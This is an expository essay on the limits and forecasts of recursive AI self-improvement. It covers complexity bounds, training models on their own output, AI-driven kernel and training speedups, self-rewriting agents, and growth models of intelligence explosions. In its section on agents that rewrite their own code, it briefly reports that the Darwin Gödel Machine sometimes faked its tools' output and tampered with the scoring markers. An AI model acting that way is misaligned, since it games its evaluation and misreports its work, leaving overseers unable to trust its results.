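A billion rounds of self-improvement can thus add only about 30 bits, roughly enough to store four letters. The same argument applies to the steps of a single run, so a program's state can gain only about as many bits of complexity as it takes to write down the number of steps.

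The mailing-list post *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) lists, among arguments against recursive self-improvement, the stricter claim that a machine cannot output a more complex machine at all. Peter de Blanc refuted this with a machine that outputs a copy of itself with the model number increased by one. Only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given level, so some machine in the series must output a more complex one. The logarithm in the formula allows for such counting.

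Mahoney later defined a self-improving program as one whose successive versions get better at a fixed goal, and proved that the complexity of the nth version grows at most as log n. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, concludes from this proof that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. But Mahoney conceded, in an exchange with Denis (2008) on the same mailing list, that his definition did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program with a goal. If the bound ruled out useful self-improvement, it would also rule out much ordinary computing.

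### Training a model on its own output

A language model can produce unlimited text, so developers could train its successor on that text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this achieves nothing without some other signal. Let Q be the probabilities the old model gives to different texts, and R those of its successor. If the successor learns only to predict the old model's output, its average error, by the usual measure, is

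H(Q) + D(Q, R)

The first term depends only on the old model. The second measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are equal. So the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model, and the process starts at a fixed point.

This assumes unlimited samples and perfect training. With a finite sample, rare outputs may be missing by chance, and the successor never learns them. Zenil and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which each generation adopts the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous one. They measure diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ, and each generation loses 1/N of it on average. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 1,000 generations, and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Training a real neural network is more complicated, so these figures only illustrate how the loss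 arises.

A little outside data can prevent the decline. If each round mixes in a share of data from a fixed outside source, and sampling errors are ignored, the model converges to that source even as the share shrinks towards zero, provided that the shares add up to an unlimited total. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model's distance from the source falls to 1% of its original value after 99 rounds and approaches zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite total, the distance never falls below half its original value.

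Besides data, the outside signal can be a proof checker, an experiment or a measured running time, since any of these can reject a proposal however highly the model rates it. Zenil and colleagues say that recent AI systems such as Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical language models, so their result does not show that such systems cannot improve themselves.

### Useful results that add no complexity

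Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time. A short program can prove any provable theorem by going through all possible proofs until it reaches one that proves the theorem. By this measure, the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that such a program reached would be hardly more complex than the axioms and the statement of the theorem. Yet mathematicians had both for decades before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

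Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a simulation in which 10^44 organisms evolve and compete. However capable the winner is, it is no more complex than the program that specifies the tournament. A few million random changes to the organisms would add far more complexity, but probably no ability. McCabe (2008) made a similar point in reply to de Blanc, noting that a billion PCs are much more useful than one but not correspondingly more complex.

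Yampolskiy also argues more generally that if a program rewrites itself and then solves a problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so the original program could already solve the problem. This is true if time doesn't matter. But in reply to a similar argument, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that the new program may run much faster than the old one could simulate it. A program that needs a thousand years to solve a problem is of little use, even if it would eventually succeed.

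Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of n positions, one of which contains a 1 and the rest 0. The full list determines where the 1 is, but a program that has checked only b positions knows less. On average it has gained

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits of information about the location. For a list of 1,024 positions, this is 0 bits at the start, 5.5 after checking half of them and 10 at the end. The list never changes, so all the gain comes from computation.

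Self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself, does the same on a large scale. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position. A short program could find those moves by examining every possible game, but it would never finish in practice. A program that plays itself and keeps what wins can develop, with limited computation, a strategy that picks good moves in seconds. If its random choices come from a deterministic formula, the complexity bound holds throughout, yet the program may improve from a beginner's level to well beyond any human player's. The result on self-training doesn't apply because the rules determine the winner, not the program's own judgement.

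A program with a reliable test can therefore improve even without new data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that those with stronger verifiers demonstrate stronger self-improvement. Formal checkers are the strongest verifiers, and a model's own assessment of its work is the weakest. Nearly all the papers study improvement against a fixed outside test, rather than systems that also rewrite the test.

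Computation cannot replace observation when the missing information concerns the outside world. Under the data-processing inequality, processing observations cannot produce more information about their source than the observations contain. For example, a program can't work out from its own text how long one of its loops takes on an unfamiliar processor, but it can run the loop and time it. Once the program uses that measurement, it has an input, so the bound for closed programs no longer applies.

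## AI systems that speed up their own code and training

Ordinary programs train and run AI models, and the models have become good at speeding up such programs. An AI system can therefore speed up its own training and operation. The overall gain depends on what share of the total work the improved program does, and on whether the gain makes the next improvement easier to find.

### A faster kernel for Gemini

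In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, the language model Gemini proposes changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database stores the versions for use in later prompts. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up part of the software that trains Gemini.

Gemini's training uses a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, to multiply large matrices. The kernel splits the matrices into blocks, and its speed depends on the block sizes. AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for choosing those sizes, which made the kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The rule changes how the kernel divides up the work but not the product it computes, so the change is meaning-preserving.

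Amdahl's law gives the fraction f of training time that the kernel must have taken. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, so

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

which makes f about 0.053. The kernel therefore took roughly 5% of training time. (The 1% is a rounded figure, so the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 8%.) Had AlphaEvolve reduced the kernel's cost to nothing, training would have been only 5.3% shorter. Making the same kernel another 23% faster would save 0.8% of the original training time, and each further repetition would save less.

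To keep cutting training time by 1%, AlphaEvolve has to move on to other parts of the software. Halving the training time would take 69 such cuts, each removing 1% of the time left after the previous cut.

This gain fed back into AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, but only weakly. The faster kernel would shorten a 100-day training run by one day, but wouldn't make the resulting model better at finding kernels. Google could use the saved day for more training, which might make the model very slightly better. One round of this loop also took months. The saving in engineers' time was larger, since days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert work on the kernel.

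A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, and one of its circuit designs went into those chips. Later versions of Gemini will also benefit, but only after Google has manufactured the chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in fast memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's own training time.

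### How much room the starting code leaves

Anthropic reports speedups far larger than 1%. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new version of its model Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

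Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and doesn't apply to real training runs. The comparison between the two models is more informative because both started from the same code. Even that comparison overstates a developer's gain if the code is one part of a larger job. If the code took 5% of the job's time, like the kernel in Gemini, speeding it up by a factor of 3 would shorten the job by 3.3%, and a factor of 52 would shorten it by 4.9%.

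The test also doesn't lead to another round of improvement by itself, because the small model isn't used to build the next Claude. However, Anthropic can apply the same skill to the code used to build it.

AI models have gained much less on code that people have already worked hard on. The newsletter item *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* summarizes an experiment by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which six models tried to improve a project that had already received about $250,000 worth of human effort. Each model could spend up to $10,000 on computing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of 1 to 1.5%. METR did not include the strongest models of the time, such as Opus 5.

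Those models worked alone, whereas METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much a better model helps people. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot for a new method of measurement, but it tested something close to one step of the loop, because a newer model was helping people speed up training.

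### Automated experiments on small models

An AI agent can also run experiments on a training program by itself. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simple system for this, called autoresearch, in 2026. The agent changes a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes, and checks one measure of the model's quality. It keeps the change if the measure has improved and otherwise restores the previous script.

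According to the essay *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an AI agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes worth keeping. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%. They also helped a model with twice as many layers. On average, the agent needed about 35 experiments to find each change, and each change cut training time by about 0.6%.

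Each change that the agent keeps becomes the starting point for the next experiment, so the gains accumulate in the script. A faster script also completes more training in each five-minute test. But the agent runs on a different, much larger model that the experiments don't change, so it doesn't get better at proposing experiments.

The gains slow down in longer runs. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* presents 153 runs in which agents tried to make a small language model's training more efficient, a task with an established human record. The table shows what percentage of the gap between the starting point and that record some of the best agents closed. The one-day results are Prime Intellect's raw scores converted to the same percentages.

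| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed in total | Agent time | Average per day after the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days | 5% |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days | 11% |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days | 3% |

Every agent in the table made faster progress on the first day than afterwards. Fable 5 took almost eight more days to repeat its first day's gain. The runs had different lengths, so their totals aren't a fair way to compare the models. But after one day, the fastest agent had closed two and a half times as much of the gap as the slowest.

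Replacing the model can therefore do more than running the old one for longer. Another example is Anthropic's programming test for job applicants, who have to make a program run in as few machine cycles as possible. The blog post *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* lists Anthropic's own results. Opus 4 reached 2,164 cycles after many hours. Its successor, Opus 4.5, reached 1,790 after a casual session, about as good as the best human performance in two hours, and 1,579 after two hours of more systematic search.

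### Agents that rewrite their own code

The layer of ordinary code around an agent's language model, often called scaffolding or a harness, contains the instructions to the model, its tools and memory, and the rules for what to do next. An agent that can write software can rewrite this code.

An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, from 2023. It starts with a short program called the improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. An improver can be scored too, by the average quality of the programs it returns on a set of tasks. It can therefore take itself as input:

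```
improver1 = improver0(improver0, score for improvers)
improver2 = improver1(improver1, score for improvers)
```

This differs from running the toy transformer Trim on its own text, because the new improver doesn't have to compute the same function as the old one. It may try more candidates, or combine parts of several good ones, and so find programs the old one would have missed. But STOP does not change the language model that produces every suggestion.

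The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, is a coding agent that edits its own code. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it tests its rewrites instead of proving that they are beneficial. In each round, the system picks a version from an archive of past versions, has it edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. The archive includes versions that were not the best of their time, so a series of edits can lower performance at first and still lead to a better version later.

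*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agent raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. The agent also sometimes faked the output of its tools and tampered with the markers used to score it. Its developers had kept the final checks outside the loop, under human control.

The system cannot repeat this gain, since another factor of 2.5 would require a score of 125%. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, their curve must eventually flatten, whether or not the agent is getting better at improving itself.

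The fixed language model may limit improvement more than the test does. A later system called SIA can rewrite its scaffolding and also train the language model. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that changes to the scaffolding alone raised SIA's score on a task of classifying Chinese legal texts to 50%, and that training the model as well raised it to 70%. The scaffolding changes affected how the agent searched for an answer, but the knowledge stored in the model could change only through training.

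Weak models also gain more from better scaffolding than strong ones do. HarnessX, another system from 2026, improved results on five benchmarks by 14.5% on average and by up to 44%, with the largest gains where the original agent did worst. Stronger models already worked around many of the faults it fixed. Both HarnessX and SIA were tested on the same tasks they had used for improvement, so some of the gains may not carry over to new tasks.

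### Testing whether the improver has improved

An agent with a rising score is getting better at its tasks but may not be getting better at finding improvements, which is necessary for growth to compound. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this distinction central to *What Improves, Who Drives It*, their review of several hundred papers. They point out that a system can keep producing better agents with an update strategy that never changes.

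Among agents that edit their own code, a better programmer is not necessarily better at reprogramming itself. Work on HGM, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, found that an agent's current score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. HGM therefore chooses which agents to develop by estimating the potential of each agent's whole line of descent.

A more direct test gives two improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares the agents they produce. Hyperagents, a 2026 system in which the agent can also rewrite the procedure that generates new agents, uses a similar measure. It freezes the procedure, lets it generate a fixed number of candidates, and scores it by how much better the chosen candidate is than the starting agent. Liu and colleagues note that generating the same number of candidates can require different amounts of resources.

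Two experiments made such comparisons and had different results. In the first, the system MetaRSI-v1 changed its training data, scaffolding and model, and could also update the policies that govern these changes. From the same starting point, a copy with updated policies gained 7.2 points in the second term of the experiment, and a copy without the update gained 4.9. Over five terms, the total gains were 26.2 points with updates and 20.7 without.

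Updating the improver helped, but the gain per term still declined for both copies. The experimenters counted the computation used for the update separately, so some of the advantage may have come from extra computation.

In the second experiment, a system called AIDE² repeatedly rewrote an agent that does AI research, while the outer program that did the rewriting stayed fixed. The experimenters then replaced the outer program with one of the rewritten agents. In three runs of 50 steps each, it produced agents that scored about the same as those from the original outer program (0.780 and 0.782). The rewriting had produced a better research agent, but there was no sign that this agent was better at rewriting others. With only three runs on each side, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

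More generally, a short run may not show whether an agent's improvement is accelerating. Suppose one improver adds 5 points to an agent's score every round, while another starts at 5 points and becomes 5% more effective each round. After five rounds they have added 25 and 27.6 points. On a test with 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 5 points, so the test couldn't distinguish them. After 12 rounds the difference is clear, at 60 and 79.6 points. But if both agents started at 20%, the better one would be at almost 100%, and the test couldn't measure further gains.

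To see compounding, experimenters need many rounds of self-improvement, repeated runs, and a measure that is not close to its limit. Running time qualifies in principle, though Amdahl's law may stop it from falling further for reasons unrelated to compounding.

Chen and colleagues use the term "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed external test, and they expect it to converge. They contrast it with open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes its criteria or the machinery of improvement. By that definition, STOP and Hyperagents are partly open-ended because they rewrite some of that machinery, but they still optimize a fixed metric.

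### Choosing better experiments

One can also compare improvers without running a loop, by giving them the same research problem and measuring how efficiently they solve it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for 20 AI models and 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or person being tested acts as the researcher. The researcher describes an experiment in words, reads the resulting report and decides what to try next. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiment on a single GPU. The researcher has up to 40 hours of GPU time.

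Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best human attempt at each task. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, mostly for their time.

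A higher multiplier indicates a better improver because the set-up rules out most other explanations. Every researcher has the same chip and the same programmer, so a model gains nothing by writing faster code. It gains almost nothing by thinking faster, since only the chip's working time counts towards the 40 hours, although the whole run is limited to 120 hours. A version of Opus 5.5 that ran twice as fast but proposed the same experiments would get the same multiplier, much as a faster Trim finds the same deletions. To get a higher one, a model has to choose more informative experiments or draw better conclusions from them.

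The multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the final scores models reach in 40 hours, relative to the experts' scores, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Both trends can hold because extra computing has diminishing returns. If each doubling of chip time raised the score by a tenth, a model that was twice as efficient would score only a tenth higher. Returns diminish even faster for superoptimizers, where searching ten times as fast may extend the search to programs only half an instruction longer. The final scores may therefore be a better measure of how much further a research project gets in a fixed time, while the multiplier may be a better measure of how soon it reaches a result that experts could also have reached.

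The results of TasteVal's tasks don't go into the models, so they don't contribute to a further round of improvement. The three-month trend is across models that companies built with human researchers and growing amounts of computing power. It shows that successive models are better at choosing experiments, but not how much of the improvement came from earlier models' help.

The models also succeeded without original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions by novelty. Most of the better ones combined known methods, some modified a known method, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human solutions contained none either, so doing well on the tasks apparently didn't require new components, though it might once the known methods are used up.

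Real research rarely comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The lower figures may also understate the models' ability relative to the experts, who had worked with the score.

### What people still do

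Anthropic reports in its essay that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code. Anthropic says the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, which Anthropic also thinks was somewhat high.

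These gains help speed up the next round of development, because Anthropic's staff use Claude to build the next Claude. But other parts of the work now limit the gains. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as a case of Amdahl's law.

The essay argues that even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because people could concentrate on setting directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work. Amdahl's law suggests that this acceleration has a limit. If setting directions takes between 1 and 9% of the original working time and people can't do it any faster, automating everything else speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 11 to 100. That would be an enormous change, but the acceleration would end there unless AI also took over setting directions or sped it up.

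There is some evidence that a model could help choose the next step in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been a good one, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

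In another experiment, Claude-based agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best results one could expect. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

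A model's ability to judge which projects are worth doing is harder to measure, because researchers often disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had said which proposal they preferred in each pair, and other researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI. Yang pointed out that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve. He considers checking the results the main obstacle, since a system that can't tell whether its new version is any good may not get past the first round of improvement.

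## How the limits enter forecasts of AI progress

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his readers argued about whether the gains from self-improving software would compound. Forecasters have since expressed the question as an equation, which shows where a formal limit on speedup would matter.

### The argument about the single bond

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 as well. Cumulative earnings now grow by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, but that rate stays constant. If the friend instead had $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, the holding would grow by 4% a year and reach about seven times its original size in 50 years. A self-optimizing compiler is like the $10,000 bond because it speeds itself up once,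 in the second stage of its bootstrap, and the extra speed leads to no further improvement.

Yudkowsky distinguished the two cases by imagining a windfall and asking whether later growth would speed up. If Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, he guessed, the number of transistors on a chip would double every 17 months instead of every 18, which is a weak loop. But suppose the engineers were software running on the chips they designed. After the first doubling, which would take 18 months, they would think twice as fast and finish the next in 9 months, then 4.5, and so on, so all the doublings would take no more than 36 months. He did not consider this second case realistic and used it only to illustrate a strong loop.

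The economist Robin Hanson replied that "recursive" could mean either accelerating growth or a loop in which each factor encourages the next. It is an open question whether any particular process is recursive in the first sense, and whether any particular loop of the second kind accelerates, since some do not. He also objected that Yudkowsky's model left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models.

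Yudkowsky largely agreed that a loop alone isn't enough. He had already considered a compiler that searches for optimizations until its time runs out. If the first round makes it 20% faster, it does 20% more optimizing in the next, which brings the total speedup to 24%. Another round brings it to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25% because each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before. He and Hanson disagreed instead about whether AI would have a strong enough loop, and neither had data on that.

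Tim Tyler, another reader, argued that machines had long been helping to improve machines. Intel's chips help people write software and design components that Intel then uses, and he thought such cycles were why technology advances steadily. He had worked on tools that restructure programs automatically, and had seen them improve in many small steps without any sudden jump. Someone objected that people had written all those steps. That objection is weaker now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

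A former Intel engineer agreed with Tyler on the facts. Chip design depends on physical simulations, so faster computers speed it up roughly in proportion, and the engineer estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known how much the work relied on simulation. But the engineer assumed, conservatively, that faster computers would not speed up the development of new manufacturing processes, which limits how many transistors fit on a chip. Overall growth can therefore stay steady even when one part of the work has a strong feedback loop.

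### The growth equation

Forecasters often describe such loops with an equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A measures AI capability or efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The growth exponent p determines how much the present level of A contributes to further progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

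| p | Growth | Time for each doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | linear | twice the previous one |
| 1/2 | with the square of time | 1.41 times the previous one |
| 1 | exponential | same as the previous one |
| 2 | towards a vertical asymptote | half the previous one |

The friend with the single bond has p = 0, the friend who reinvests has p = 1, and the engineers running on their own chips have p = 2. For any p above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so A goes to infinity at a definite date. Forecasters who use the equation expect something to stop the growth before then.

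The philosopher Toby Ord derives p from a model of research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find as A rises. With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential.

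Now let AI systems do the research, and let A measure how efficiently they use their chips. With C chips, the amount of labour is L = C × A, since doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the number of chips is fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when λ/β > 1.

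The ratio λ/β can be estimated from past research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In Jones's model, A grows at a steady percentage rate only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so A must double λ/β times when research labour doubles. This ratio is the returns to software R&D, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (If labour grows exponentially, cumulative input doubles as often as labour does.)

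If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then p is 1.1 and the returns are 1.2. Ord uses the letter r for p, while other forecasters use it for the returns. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but the returns alone don't determine p. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the returns are still 1.2, but p is only 1.05.

The table compares three values of β, assuming λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a month. The last column uses a 100,000-fold gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a software explosion could produce a gain that large, though returns might diminish sooner.

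| β | p | Returns | Second doubling | Gain of 1,000 times | Gain of 100,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 1.07 months | 13.9 months | 30.1 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 month | 10.0 months | 16.6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.93 months | 7.4 months | 10.2 months |

The last row reaches its vertical asymptote after 14.9 months. Progress in the first row slows forever, yet it still reaches a 1,000-fold gain in little more than a year. The second doubling differs by only about 7% from one row to the next, so it would be hard to tell from early measurements which row applies.

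### Estimates of the returns to software R&D

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) collected estimates of the returns in several fields, mostly from the research group Epoch. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

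These figures leave out better scaffolding and improvements in what AI can do, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed, because past researchers could run more experiments every year. Growing computing power may also have kept letting researchers work at new scales, where easy improvements were still available. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

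They put the chance of an accelerating software explosion at 30 to 60%, given fixed hardware and AI that can do all of AI research. But progress could be fast even without one. If the returns were 0.7 and the first doubling took 30 days, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a gain of about 30 times in the first year. With returns of 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. (These figures assume that λ is 1, so that researchers never get in one another's way.)

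Newer data haven't settled whether the returns are above or below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mainly measures the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. Its pooled estimate of efficiency growth is 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, and it cites growth in laboratory staff of 0.85 to 0.88. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives returns of 1.05 to 1.08. Using the paper's preferred single estimate of efficiency growth, 1.17, would give 1.33 to 1.38.

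The result also depends on what counts as research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both staff and computing power, weighted by what companies spend on each. It cites annual growth of 2 to 3 times in staff and 3.3 times in chips. The table shows the returns for three rates of software progress that the paper also cites, assuming that staff grows 2.5 times a year and each input gets half the spending.

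| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Returns, counting staff only | Returns, counting staff and chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 2.5 times | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.44 | 0.38 |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that existing estimates mostly measure how efficiently developers can train models, and the returns for running them may differ. All the data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so it is hard to separate the effect of computing power from that of the researchers. With a fixed supply of chips, the returns would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

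### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but real systems improve in rounds. A model can help develop the next one only after it has been trained. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach a vertical asymptote unless the generation time approaches zero.

Suppose each round adds A² to A, a rule that would give an asymptote in the continuous equation. Starting from 2, successive rounds give 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows extremely fast but is still finite after any number of rounds. If rounds can't be shorter than some minimum, such as a month, only finitely many fit into any period, so A never becomes infinite.

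A has a vertical asymptote exactly when the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains in A have an infinite one. Even small gains are enough if the rounds get shorter fast enough. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding just 1 to A each round would take it past every limit before the two years were over. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time grows without bound, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains.

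Eth and Davidson considered training time as a possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion and suggested that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one is 10% shorter, all the runs together take at most 20 months, however many there are. If each is 25% shorter, they take at most eight. In this model, training delays an intelligence explosion but doesn't prevent it.

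Ord expects the generation time to stop shrinking at some minimum. The loops that contribute to AI progress vary widely in length. Developing new machines for making chips takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and redesigning an agent's scaffolding can take seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements if the rest stays the same. The slower loops include steps that take a minimum time, however intelligent the researcher is.

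Progress might still be fast with such a floor. Suppose training runs start at 60 days and get 10% shorter each time, but can't take less than a week. They reach the floor after 21 runs, or about 18 months. If each run after that doubled A, growth would be exponential, with 52 doublings a year. The possible 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency is fewer than 17 doublings, so at that pace software could achieve all of it within 17 weeks.

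Ord thinks AI progress might go through several phases. It would be exponential while people do the research, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, then become exponential again at a much higher rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, it would level off as A approaches a ceiling. Rising growth rates during the accelerating phase wouldn't imply a vertical asymptote. If A grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as large after a year, but it would remain finite at every date.

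### Where the formal bounds would appear

The theorems in earlier sections hold only under certain premises. AI development includes work that meets each premise and work that doesn't.

| Premise | Work that meets it | Work that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output computes the same function | faster kernels, compilers, exact code for running a model | new architectures, retrained models, weights rounded to fewer digits |
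| The method of transformation is fixed | a compiler's rules, an agent with an unchanging model | research in which each model helps to build the next |
| Nothing is learned from outside | a compiler that reads only source code | kernels tuned by timing them, new training data, experiments |
| The machine is fixed | optimizing code for installed chips | buying or designing new chips |
| Only running time counts | cheaper training of the same model | a model that solves problems its predecessor could not |

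Suppose developers could only make changes that leave a model's answers exactly as they were. The growth equation would still contain a loop, because a cheaper model means more AI researchers on the same chips. But a program that has to compute a given function usually can't be sped up forever. If efficiency has a maximum A_max, a simple way to include it is

dA/dt = kA^p × (1 − A/A_max)

As A approaches the maximum, the last factor falls to zero and progress stops, even if p is 2. The linear speedup theorem for specializers guarantees such a limit for a fixed program and known input, but it doesn't determine whether the limit is a factor of 2 or a million. Retraining replaces the program with one that computes a different function, so the old maximum no longer applies. There may be a higher maximum, but the theorem gives no information about it.

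A fixed method weakens the loop or breaks it. The toy transformer Trim stops after one round because being faster doesn't help it find anything new. A fixed search that runs for a set time benefits from extra speed, but often only a little. For the hypothetical superoptimizer with 100 choices for each instruction, the returns to more searching were 0.15 even on generous assumptions, far below the threshold of 1. A poor method therefore appears as a low λ/β in the growth equation. This ratio can rise when a new model takes over the search and proposes better candidates, so it may not stay the same over many rounds.

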